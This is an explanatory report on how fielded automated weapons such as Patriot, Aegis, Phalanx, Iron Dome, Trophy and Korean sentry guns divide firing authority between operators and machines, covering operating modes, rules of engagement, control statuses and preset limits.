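# How fielded automated weapons divide authority between people and machines

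## What an automated weapon does and where people come in

An automated weapon carries out some or all of the steps of an attack, from finding an object to firing at it, without a person acting at each step. Most of those in service protect ships, airfields, cities or tanks against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft. A smaller group includes sentry guns, which watch a border or perimeter, and loitering munitions, which fly over an area, find a target and destroy themselves in striking it.

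Automated weapons are older than the debate about them. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), dates the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, to the Second World War. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces the postwar American effort to build such systems to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the threat of atomic attack by air. Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted missile battery, and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, followed in the 1980s and are among the best documented.

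The software in these older systems follows fixed if-then rules and mostly does geometry and arithmetic on radar returns. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, stressed in April 2026 that the same input to such a system produces the same output and that engineers can trace why, which they often cannot do with machine learning.

### One object through the engagement chain

Suppose an unknown object is flying towards a defended base. What follows is a sequence that soldiers call "detect-to-engage" or the kill chain.

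An automated weapon starts by detecting objects. A radar sends out radio signals and registers the reflections without human help. But planners have already shaped what the weapon can detect by choosing the sensors and where to put them, and a badly placed radar will miss things that no operator can recover.

A machine process or a human operator has to evaluate radar returns before they become a track, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff define in their 2017 doctrine on air and missile threats as "a digital representation of an object". The track holds the object's position and speed and, later, its assigned identity. Units share tracks over data links, and every later step toward firing uses the track rather than the object itself, so a mistake in the track can carry over to other units and later steps. An operator can check the track against other sensors. Under the doctrine, units should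 clear up ambiguities before firing whenever time allows.

Classification determines what kind of object the track represents, usually from its path and speed. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun used as a ship's last line of defence, is a simple example. Its computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a set speed range, which the crew can adjust by hand. These checks can't distinguish a missile from an aircraft on the same path at the same speed. A person can use information the radar does not measure, such as a radio call or an airline schedule.

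Identification classifies an object as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish positive identification, which uses physical evidence (someone sees the aircraft or detects its electronic emissions), from procedural identification, which uses behaviour. Under the procedural method, an aircraft that keeps to its assigned corridor, height and timing counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it.

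The best known positive method is identification friend or foe, or IFF. The defender's equipment sends a coded query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft returns the correct answer. According to SIPRI, IFF can in practice only confirm friends. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, or an ally with a broken transponder or the wrong code. In November 2001 a Pentagon council directed the US services to strengthen their procedures for Mode 4, the encrypted military version of IFF. The resulting manual was the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002). Last-ditch guns like Phalanx mostly don't use IFF.

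Aegis ships and Patriot batteries can also assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or "inadvertent protection for the enemy".

The next step is deciding whether to fire. If there are several hostile tracks, the computer ranks them. A ship's gun generally takes the most imminent threat first, while Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, calculates where a rocket will probably land and whether it is worth an interceptor. Somebody must then release the weapon, or must already have set the system to release it. US doctrine separates the authority to identify a track, the authority to commit (to get a weapon ready against it) and the authority to engage. A commander can delegate the authority to commit and keep the authority to engage, and even a unit that holds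 both must treat engagement as a separate decision. A person can probably add most at this point, because the rules of engagement, the political situation and the option of waiting a little longer all affect the choice, and the track contains none of them.

After that the machine does nearly everything. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a US Army handbook chapter, describes the steps from the launch command to the arming of the fuse and gives the crew no task in any of them. The weapons control computer sends the launch command to a launcher by cable or radio. The missile does not ignite if its start-up checks find a fault. Once the missile is in the air, the radar picks it up and opens a two-way data link, and the computer steers it close to the target. The missile's seeker then acquires the target, which the radar keeps illuminating, and the fuse arms at the proper time.

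The remaining human role is to abort an attack. SIPRI describes operators of air defence systems as always able to do this, but how useful that ability is depends on when they use it. Before launch, the only drawback of stopping is the risk of being hit. After launch, operators can stop a missile only if it can still be destroyed or diverted in the seconds that remain, and they cannot recall a shell.

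### Permission, veto and conditions

People can hold authority over this chain in three ways. They can require approval for each shot. They can hold a veto, so that the weapon fires unless somebody stops it. Or they can set conditions in advance, such as a zone, a speed band, a type of target or a period of time, and leave the weapon to act within them. An operator who does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or lack of time, prevents the shot under the first arrangement but allows it under the second.

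The first two arrangements are usually called human in the loop and human on the loop. Conditions set in advance have no such name, perhaps because they are always present. Even a weapon that waits for approval has limits that somebody entered beforehand. Some weapons rely on these conditions alone. Work gives the example of CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979. People decided only what type of target it would attack and where to lay it. Once activated, it would listen for a hostile submarine and release a torpedo at it with no further human action. Work considers the risk of error extremely low, because the mine ignored surface ships and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

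Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of events. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. By this definition, a Patriot battery in automatic mode is autonomous even though a crew is watching it.

A crew can switch the same battery between in-the-loop and on-the-loop control. A 1987 US Army manual describes Patriot's automatic and semiautomatic engagement modes and, separately, its automatic and manual identification modes. A large raid can overwhelm people who must approve every shot, but automatic engagement is dangerous when friendly aircraft are overhead. Work notes that both Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control for that reason. According to SIPRI, Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise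 missiles.

Researchers do not all draw the line between the two loops in the same place. SIPRI puts a person in the loop whenever the operator must approve the launch. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, adapt a scale with five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- people deliberate about a specific target before attacking;
- people choose from a list of targets that a program suggests;
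- the program selects the target and a person must approve;
- the program selects the target and a person has limited time to veto;
- the program selects the target and attacks with no human involvement.

They count only the first two as in the loop. In their view, an operator who approves the program's choice is already on the loop because the operator is reacting to a suggestion, and at machine speed the approval is in practice only a chance to veto within a time limit.

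A required approval is formally a permission because the weapon does not fire without it, and this can usually be established from a manual. But an operator with a few seconds and no independent information may approve a shot with as little thought as another operator gives to not vetoing one. Finding out whether that happened requires evidence about the operator's time, information and training, not just the name of the mode.

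Headquarters and the units below them divide authority in a similar way. Under what US doctrine calls centralised control, a firing unit must ask a higher echelon for permission to engage each track. Under decentralised control, the higher echelon watches and intervenes only when necessary. A crew may therefore be in the loop for its own launcher while its headquarters can only veto the crew's decisions. (In the doctrine's third mode, "autonomous operations", a unit has lost all contact with its headquarters. The term does not refer to machine autonomy.) The level of authority also varies with the target. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the lowest-level short-range units may engage cruise missiles and drones on their own authority, while the decision to engage enemy aircraft normally stays at a higher level. Centralised control is the normal choice against aircraft because it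 lowers the chance of shooting down a friendly one.

Much of the public argument about these arrangements uses the phrase "meaningful human control", the idea that people should have enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force for it to be their decision. People disagree about how much is enough. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013 partly to start a discussion, and SIPRI researchers at a UN meeting in September 2025 found that states were still trying to agree on what human element to require.

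### How common these weapons are and why most of them defend

SIPRI found in 2017 that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems and that 63 of them had deployed more than one type. Far fewer countries make them. The United States produces the widest variety (11 systems), followed by Russia (8). Bode and Watts still relied on the figure of 89 in 2021, and they also cite an estimate of about 2,000 close-in guns and missile launchers of the Phalanx type, held by more than 45 states. SIPRI identified only ten countries that had active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a tank.

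These counts are old, and today's numbers are very likely higher. SIPRI (2026) lists autonomous weapon systems among the technologies now routinely used in armed conflicts. It also describes states investing in layered "drone walls" and national missile defences such as the American Golden Dome.

Militaries automated defensive weapons first, mainly because defenders had so little time to react. Bode and Watts describe how supersonic aircraft and better missiles cut the seconds available to gunners, and how the sinking of the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* by anti-ship missiles in 1967 increased navies' concern and led to Phalanx. The British Rapier system launches a missile six seconds after detecting a target. Missile defence also suits simple rules, since an incoming missile is fast, heads straight for its target and few harmless objects resemble it. In more cluttered surroundings, militaries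 have restricted what the weapons engage. The shipboard Phalanx can fire at small boats as well as missiles, but its land version engages only incoming projectiles, a difference SIPRI attributes mainly to the greater risk to bystanders on land.

Weapons that search for targets have met more resistance, at least in the United States. Work describes LOCAAS, a small munition that could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared that the risk of hitting the wrong thing would grow with the search area and the length of the flight.

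"Defensive" describes how a weapon is used, and some weapons used defensively can also attack. Aegis is one example. The Russian exporter of the AK-630M-2, a naval gun of the same family as Phalanx, advertises it for use against "enemy manpower and firing points on the shore".

### What outsiders can find out

Much of the evidence is public. The US Army marked the handbook with the Patriot chapter for unlimited public release, and the 2017 joint doctrine is also public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a new edition in April 2023, but the US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records only a one-word change to the definition of combat identification, so the 2017 text is still a fair guide on that point. Governments have also published some test results, as well as inquiry reports on the best-known accidents, often with passages removed.

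The settings that would show how much a machine may do on a given day are mostly secret. SIPRI reports that the parameters close-in guns and active protection systems use to rank targets are classified, and that information on rules of engagement is too scarce to compare systems in detail. The public page for ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), the current American manual for crews and planners, refers readers to appendices on the military's classified network.

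Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems from open sources. They found more substantial information about the operators' role in the five failures they examined than they could generally find for the systems in the catalogue. Outsiders therefore know most about how crews and machines shared the work when the result was a disaster, and rather little about how they share it in routine operation.

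## What each operating mode lets the machine do

An operating mode determines which steps a weapon takes by itself and which wait for a person. Makers and armies label modes "manual", "semi-automatic" or "automatic", but not always with the same meanings. What the weapon does when a track has met every condition for firing and nobody acts is more informative than the label. If the weapon does not fire, the mode requires a person's permission, and if it does, the operator has at most a veto.

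Calling a weapon automatic does not establish whether a person must act before it fires. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, cite a British artillery soldier who described parts of Rapier as automatic, meaning that the radar sorts friendly aircraft from enemy ones. A person then switches Rapier to manual and engages the target, so it does not fire if the operator does nothing. Goalkeeper is a Dutch ship's gun similar to Phalanx. Its maker, Thales, also calls it automatic, but means that it carries out the whole process from surveillance to destruction, including choosing the next target, without the operator having to act.

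### Patriot

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode the computer tracks and classifies objects and helps prepare the engagement, but the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes the operator can abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (2017) is the fullest public account of how these modes came about. It is by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Hawley describes the semi-automatic mode as a modest step up from Hawk, an earlier air defence missile. The automatic mode was a much bigger jump. When he asked one of the contractor's engineers where that mode's engagement logic came from, the engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard.

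The United States briefly deployed Safeguard, its first operational system for shooting down ballistic missiles, in the 1970s. Once a person gave approval, the computer would have controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, which would have fought at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war, when people would have tolerated a great deal of risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the air is more cluttered and misclassifying a track is much more likely. Hawley thinks the Army never fully understood this difference.

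Hawley's main criticism is that the automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". For the most part, the crew can only let it run or stop it. It has few of what he calls decision leverage points, where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it is running.

The design is more at fault than the crews. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that, in general, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded a system. Patriot mostly fits this argument, although commanders found a crude workaround in 2003. After a battery shot down a British aircraft over Iraq, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that once again a battery would not fire if its crew did nothing. Someone who knew only that the battery was "in automatic" would have wrongly assumed that it could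 fire without action by the crew.

The history of Patriot's automatic mode also shows the risk of relying on written guidance. Some in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode, but early studies by Hawley and his colleagues suggested that it was unsuitable against aircraft. Its logic was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance instructing crews not to use the mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scuds. According to Hawley, the Army trusted the mode far too much after the war, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

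Patriot's identification setting is separate from its engagement mode, as the 1987 US Army manual shows, so a crew can combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. An operator must then authorise the shot, but the computer has already labelled the target. If the operator does nothing, Patriot does not launch, but any error in the label remains.

Whether a Patriot battery may fire when it hears nothing from headquarters depends on the control rule in force. The US Army's 1997 manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* describes "management by exception", in which controllers step in only to prevent prohibited engagements, so the battery may go ahead if they are silent. According to the manual, central control will be much tighter wherever friendly air forces have air superiority. Hawley reported in 2017 that the US Air Force had kept engagement authority over all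 Patriot shots since the shootdowns of 2003. Under that rule, a battery that hears nothing from above may not fire.

Short public descriptions of Patriot usually describe only one of these arrangements. Among those Watts and Bode collected, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, calls the system nearly autonomous and says only the final launch decision needs a person. This fits the semi-automatic mode. The BBC says the system can be automated and an operator can override it, which fits the automatic mode. In 2005, press releases from Raytheon, the manufacturer, advertised "man-in-the-loop (human) override". Most researchers would call this "on the loop", because an override is a veto.

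### Aegis

Aegis and Patriot have similar origins. In the late 1960s the Pentagon considered a common system for the Army and Navy but concluded that a fully shared one was impractical. *Trust in the Machine* (2019), which US Navy commander Christi Montgomery wrote at the Naval War College, compares how the two services came to use their systems.

Aegis crews add automation by entering doctrine statements, which are rules for how the computer handles tracks that meet set conditions. If no rule covers a track, operators presumably have to direct the engagement themselves, which is the manual end of the range. In semi-automatic operation, the computer classifies the track, works out how to hit it and selects a weapon, then waits for a person. At the most automatic setting, it also launches the missile, while the crew watches on consoles and can intervene.

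US Navy practice is to require human action before a launch. Crews build this requirement into the doctrine statements and back it up with the Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed switch that disables the vertical launchers. While the launchers are disabled, no missile launches unless a person acts, whatever the software would otherwise do. Predicting how a ship will behave therefore requires knowing the position of the key as well as the software setting.

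The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, describes a more automatic system. In *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, a 2021 interview in The War Zone, the company's Rich Calabrese said that Aegis could theoretically have run fully autonomously from the start, and that how far crews used this capability depended on how much they trusted it. He expected them to rely on automation more and more because "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop". He also said operators were in the loop in the sense that they know what is happening and can use "command by negation", which means the system fires unless they veto the shot.

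These accounts are compatible, because Calabrese was describing what the product can do and where it is heading, while Montgomery was describing what captains allow. Montgomery's interviews with people who had operated Aegis suggest two reasons why captains allow less than the system can do. The interviewees believed that the decision to kill belongs to the commanding officer. They also lacked confidence in the system, partly because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact and partly because radar can show contacts that do not exist, or miss real ones, in turbulent air and near coasts. The radar's error rate is classified, so an outsider can't tell whether the crews are too cautious.

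### Phalanx and its land version

Phalanx has a manual mode and an automatic mode. In manual mode the gun fires when an operator orders it to. In automatic mode, according to a description that Watts and Bode reproduce, the search radar picks up a threat at 10 miles, a second radar locks on at 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles. It keeps firing until it has destroyed or disabled the target, then moves to the next threat or ceases fire. The operator's part is a manual override, in effect a hold-fire control, and the gun fires unless someone uses it.

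A missile flying at the speed of sound takes about 40 seconds to get from 10 miles away to 2 miles away, and one flying three times as fast takes about 13 seconds. The operator has to use the hold-fire control within that time.

The result of the silence test also depends on the target. The Block 1B upgrade, which the Navy began installing in 1999, added stations where operators can see and identify a target before engaging it. Raytheon says the stations are for use at sea against helicopters and fast boats. On early versions, an operator had to point the gun at small surface targets using optical sensors. The same gun could therefore fire at a missile without human action but needed an operator to engage a small boat.

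The land version, Centurion, went to Iraq as early as 2005 to protect places such as Baghdad's Green Zone against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Raytheon says that Centurion's control stations help operators "identify and confirm incoming threats". That description leaves open whether the gun needs this confirmation before it can fire. If so, the gun cannot fire until the operator acts. If the operator confirms threats during the engagement and has only a hold-fire control, the gun can fire unless the operator stops it.

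Mistakes also happen in manual mode. In 1996, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft. A review board found that the gun was in manual control and that an officer had given the firing order too early.

### Iron Dome and Trophy

Iron Dome, like Patriot, has one mode in which an operator must approve each launch and another in which the system launches by itself, within set limits, unless someone aborts. SIPRI says the choice of mode depends on the type of threat, how imminent it is and the operational circumstances.

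In either mode, the computer first uses the predicted landing point to determine whether the rocket is worth an interceptor, and nobody has to approve a decision to leave it alone. If the computer wrongly predicts a harmless landing and the operator does nothing, the rocket gets through in either mode. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe only the decision to fire, so they tend to obscure this kind of error.

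Trophy, an Israeli active protection system for tanks and other vehicles, leaves even less room for a person to intervene. SIPRI found that all 17 such systems it identified were designed to do everything from detection to firing without human help, because there is no time for anyone to authorise or supervise a shot. It cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. The crew can override the system or shut it down, but could hardly do so within a single engagement. In practice they decide whether to have it on, which means judging beforehand whether soldiers or civilians are near the vehicle.

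Trophy also responds differently to an inactive operator than to a lost communications link. A connected operator who does nothing allows the shot, but published details suggest that on an uncrewed vehicle the system shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator.

### The Korean sentry guns

The SGR-A1, which Samsung developed and South Korea has since retired, seems always to have required a person's permission to fire. According to SIPRI, the gun could only alert an operator that somebody was in the area. The operator then took over, spoke to the person through the gun's audio equipment and decided whether to fire. Each gun reportedly needed at least an operator and a commander. Reports conflict on where it served. In 2010 the American military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* ran a headline placing armed robots in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. SIPRI says that South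 Korea never fielded the gun there, because the armistice forbids weapons in the zone, and that it tried the gun out in Iraq and Afghanistan.

DODAAM, another South Korean company, originally designed the Super aEgis II to go through the entire process alone, including questioning and warning the people it detected. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then gave it three modes. In the first, an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then manually command it to fire. In the second, the gun engages by itself while an operator supervises and can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time. DODAAM says all its customers have chosen the first mode.

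In both the supervised and unsupervised modes, the gun fires if nobody acts. The modes differ only in whether somebody is there to stop it, so the silence test, which asks what happens if nobody acts, needs a follow-up question about who could intervene. That difference can shrink in practice. Hawley concluded from his years with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

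Lawyers also disagree about whether the unsupervised mode is legal. These guns detect people mainly by heat and movement and can't tell civilians from soldiers, although the SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender. Some lawyers think this inability would make unsupervised use unlawful everywhere. Others would accept it in areas where it is reasonable to assume there are no civilians and where circumstances make the force proportionate.

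### The modes compared

Applied to each mode, the silence test gives these results:

| System | Mode | Who starts the shot | Who can stop it | Result of human silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Semi-automatic | Operator | Operator, even after launch | No shot |
| Patriot | Automatic | Computer | Operator, even after launch | Battery fires |
| Aegis | Manual | Crew | Crew | No shot |
| Aegis | Semi-automatic, the usual US practice | Commanding officer or delegate | The same people, or the Fire Inhibit Switch | No shot |
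| Aegis | Most automatic | Computer | Crew | Ship fires |
| Phalanx, at sea or on land | Manual | Operator | Operator | No shot |
| Phalanx, at sea or on land | Automatic | Computer | Operator, by holding fire | Gun fires |
| Iron Dome | Operator approves | Operator | Operator | No interceptor |
| Iron Dome | Operator supervises | Computer | Operator | Interceptor launches if the predicted impact warrants it |
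| Trophy | Switched on | Computer | Crew, mainly by switching it off beforehand | System fires |
| SGR-A1 | Only mode reported | Operator | Operator or commander | No shot |
| Super aEgis II | Password and command | Operator | Operator | No shot |
| Super aEgis II | Supervised | Computer | Operator | Gun fires |
| Super aEgis II | Unsupervised | Computer | Nobody in real time | Gun fires |

### What favours each mode

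The choice between modes depends largely on which mistake would be worse. If the machine needs the crew's approval to fire, a slow or overloaded crew may let a real attack through. If it fires unless the crew objects, such a crew may not stop it from killing civilians or people on its own side.

Automatic modes suit saturation attacks, in which too many missiles arrive for people to approve each shot individually. Even Hawley, who criticizes how the Army used Patriot, accepts this. He adds that operators can also trust a machine too little and restrict it when it should be allowed to operate automatically.

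Short warning has the same effect even when there are only a few missiles. Montgomery opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The ship's missile launchers are locked, its Aegis system needs permission to fire, and when the alarm sounds, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds from hitting. A fictional attack is not evidence that the usual Navy practice would fail, but it does show that the practice depends on having enough warning for people to act. Montgomery considers the pause for a human decision increasingly dangerous as such missiles spread.

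Semi-automatic modes are better suited to crowded or ambiguous airspace. In the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced about 41 false targets, more than four times the number of real ones. Requiring the crew to approve each engagement gives them a chance to catch some of these errors.

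Montgomery explains the contrast between the services partly by the military and political conditions each expected to face. Under its doctrine, the Army used Patriot to defend a fairly small area in wartime against a known type of threat, often with junior crews, and it accepted automatic operation. An Aegis ship faces many kinds of threat from every direction, often in peacetime near a rival's forces, where one mistaken launch could start a larger conflict.

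Crews may face both sets of conditions at once, as they did in Iraq, where ballistic missiles left little time and many friendly aircraft were flying. One compromise is to automate by type of target. Hawley mentions batteries in 2003 that were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could reserve automatic fire for ballistic missiles. This helps only if the computer classifies targets correctly, because an aircraft it mistakes for a ballistic missile would be subject to automatic fire.

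### Which modes crews have used in combat

Patriot is the best documented case, largely because Hawley wrote about it and the Army investigated its accidents. There is good evidence that crews used automatic mode against Scuds in 1991 and again in 2003. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have since used Patriot against attacks from Yemen, but Watts and Bode do not report which modes their crews chose.

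There is less evidence on close-in guns. SIPRI says only that it "is assumed" that they normally fire unless stopped, since they are the last line of defence. The mode is documented for only a few combat uses of Phalanx. One was a malfunction in 1991, when the gun on the frigate USS *Jarrett* was in automatic mode. SIPRI explains how Iron Dome commanders choose between modes in principle, but not which modes they have used against which attacks. There is little doubt about Trophy's mode, given its reaction time. Israel used Trophy in Gaza in 2014, reportedly without civilian casualties, but SIPRI found that little was known about the doctrine governing such systems.

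DODAAM sells the gun, so it has a commercial interest in its assurance about its customers, which the BBC reported in 2015. The assurance may well be true, but it describes a setting that the customers could have changed since then.

For some weapons, even which modes are available is unclear. Watts and Bode found little public information about automation in China's HQ-9 missile system or South Korea's KM-SAM. They warn that open-source reports on automation are sometimes vague or contradictory.

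## Limits set before an attack

A weapon in automatic mode fires at any track that meets its conditions. People may have chosen those conditions hours or days earlier and far away. They set them in layers, from a government's standing orders down to the numbers a crew enters at a console. Each layer normally narrows the one above it, and the main exception is the right of self-defence.

### From national rules to the firing unit

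Rules of engagement are the top layer. In the United States the Secretary of Defense approves a standing set, and commanders add measures for a particular mission. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), commanders at every level issue such rules, which must comply with the law and with the rules of more senior commanders. The rules may forbid a pilot to fire at a target beyond visual range or across an international border. They also have to allow for airliners, because civil aircraft, even an enemy country's, may use an international air corridor until the authorities close it and notify pilots. A crew therefore can't treat an aircraft as a target just because it belongs to an enemy airline.

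The next limit is how far down the chain of command the authority to engage is delegated. In an American operation the joint force commander holds this authority and normally passes it to an area air defence commander, who may pass it on to regional and sector commanders and sometimes to individual firing units. Where there is no active conflict, it may go no further than the area commander. A superior can take it back, as the US Air Force did with Patriot after the shootdowns of 2003.

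Official advice differs on how far to delegate authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want a control post to keep authority if it can manage the battle adequately, but they want authority for ballistic missile defence delegated to the lowest practical level because time is short. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), which is not binding, recommends delegating air defence authorities in general to the lowest practical level.

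Delegation can also leave gaps. Over the weekend of 4 July 2009, North Korea launched seven ballistic missiles. The United States had a clear policy on who could release interceptors against a missile heading for its own territory, but *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* (Williams 2011) recounts that it had no clear policy for tactical missiles aimed at anyone else. A crew with a working interceptor and a good track might not have known whether it was allowed to fire. Under the guidance that followed, a ship's captain may hold the authority to fire when there are only seconds to act, although strategic considerations may keep it at the highest level.

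### Free, tight and hold

Within the rules of engagement, the area air defence commander sets a weapons control status, which tells units how sure they must be of a target's identity before firing. US forces use three:

- **Weapons free:** units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** units may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
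- **Weapons hold:** units may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority.

The practical difference between weapons free and weapons tight is that a crew may engage an unknown track only under weapons free. In choosing between them, a commander decides in advance, for all unknown tracks, whether to risk firing on a friendly aircraft or letting an enemy through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles that may carry weapons of mass destruction. A commander might then accept weaker identification, and more friendly fire, to keep even one "leaker" from getting through.

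A commander can set one status for aircraft and another for ballistic missiles, or declare a free zone around important government buildings while the surrounding area stays tight. US forces generally announce the status by voice and text chat, not over the data links that carry tracks. Presumably, then, someone has to notice a change and adjust the weapon's settings, and a crew that misses the message will keep operating under the old status.

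### Self-defence and lost contact

Unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. They should try to calm the situation if there is time, and any force they use must be proportional.

Suppose a missile battery under weapons hold loses all contact with its headquarters, and a missile heads straight for it. Under US doctrine, the battery commander may fire without asking anyone, because a unit may normally engage any missile that directly threatens it, even a friendly one. But if an unidentified aircraft flies past 30 miles away and shows no hostile intent, losing contact gives the commander no extra authority. The commander has full responsibility for the battery's weapons but must still apply the existing rules of engagement, the last control status and any earlier orders.

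It is less clear whom a crew may defend. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow it to defend other US forces nearby and anyone else named in the mission's rules. The US Air Force is more cautious, writing that self-defence "may or may not extend to defense of others" and that special instructions normally specify whether it does. The crew of a battery guarding an airfield needs to know this beforehand, because an attacker will often aim at the airfield rather than the battery.

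US Marine Corps doctrine treats poor communications as a normal condition of war and expects authority to move to subordinates when central direction becomes impractical, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026). A shared understanding of the commander's intent is supposed to keep the force working together. Superiors can control a unit that is out of contact only through guidance they gave it in advance.

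### Doctrine statements

The bottom layer is the machine's settings, which on an Aegis ship include doctrine statements. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for combat system manuals, describes people inserting doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions to threats". Each statement works as an if-then rule and can trigger actions that include firing.

In principle a rule can test anything the track contains, such as speed, altitude, range, bearing (the object's direction from the ship) and IFF reply. The values that real ships use are not public. The following rule is invented and is probably simpler than a real one. A ship's crew expects an attack from a coast to the north-west and enters:

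*If speed is at least 500 mph, and altitude is at most 1,000 feet, and range is at most 20 miles, and bearing is between 270° and 360°, and there is no valid military IFF reply, then engage.*

Four tracks then appear. The last two columns give the result under this rule and under a tighter version.

| Track | Speed (mph) | Altitude (feet) | Range (miles) | Bearing | Valid military IFF reply | Original rule | Minimum speed raised to 600 mph |
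|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 560 | 30 | 12 | 310° | No | Engaged | Not engaged |
| Returning jet, IFF working | 580 | 800 | 15 | 320° | Yes | Not engaged | Not engaged |
| Same jet, IFF failed | 580 | 800 | 15 | 320° | No | Engaged | Not engaged |
| Airliner | 530 | 35,000 | 18 | 300° | No | Not engaged | Not engaged |

Under the original rule, the ship fires at the missile and at the friendly jet whose IFF has failed, because both meet all five conditions. Only altitude protects the airliner, because its civil transponder can't give the encrypted military reply. "Not engaged" means only that this rule does not cause the ship to fire. The crew could still engage the track by hand, or another rule might cover it.

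Now suppose the crew hears that some jets are coming home with damaged transponders and raises the minimum speed for automatic fire to 600 mph. The system will no longer fire automatically at the jet, but it won't fire automatically at the missile either, and the missile will reach the ship in about 77 seconds unless somebody notices it and acts. No other minimum speed would solve the problem, because the missile is slower than the jet and any minimum high enough to exclude the jet also excludes the missile.

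Changing the altitude limit works better for these two tracks. If the crew restores the original speed and lowers the ceiling to 100 feet, the ship still fires at the missile and not at the jet. But a different missile might cruise at 300 feet and drop to 30 feet only for its last 3 miles. At 560 mph, the original rule would cover that missile for about the last two minutes before impact, while the tighter rule would cover it for only about the last 19 seconds. The better limit depends on which missiles the enemy has, and the crew has to guess that in advance.

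The rule also has to fit the control status. Its last condition resembles weapons free, because the lack of a friendly reply counts in favour of firing. Under weapons tight, the crew could fire only if the identification criteria approved by the joint force commander allowed it to identify a low, fast track from that direction as hostile.

### Corridors, zones and time limits

Planners can tell friendly aircraft where and when to fly instead of changing a threshold. A minimum-risk route is a corridor meant to get them past their own side's defences. The airspace control order, which all parts of the force must follow, sets out such measures for defined periods.

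In the invented example, the crew could keep the original rule and exempt bearings from 315° to 325° between 14:00 and 14:20. A jet with failed IFF that returns on 320° at 14:10 would then be safe, and the ship would still fire at the missile on 310°. But the ship would fire at the same jet if it arrived at 14:25, and it would not fire automatically at a missile that came down the corridor at 14:10. A real corridor would also have a width and a height, which would make the gap smaller but not close it.

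Planners can reduce both risks. Fighters may inspect returning formations to make sure no enemy aircraft is following them home, and the airspace plan must include procedures for bringing back aircraft that cannot identify themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also advise keeping friendly corridors, where possible, out of range of units that identify aircraft only by eye, since those units often can't tell where a corridor begins.

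Airspace is divided into zones according to which weapons normally engage targets there. Surface-to-air missiles are used in a missile engagement zone, and fighters in a fighter engagement zone. A joint engagement zone allows both at once, and commanders should use one only when they are very confident that they know where their own fighters are. Ships generally have a missile zone that moves with them, centred on an aircraft carrier or other valuable vessel. An air base may have a base defence zone, which extends only as far as the range of its short-range weapons and has its own entry, exit and IFF procedures.

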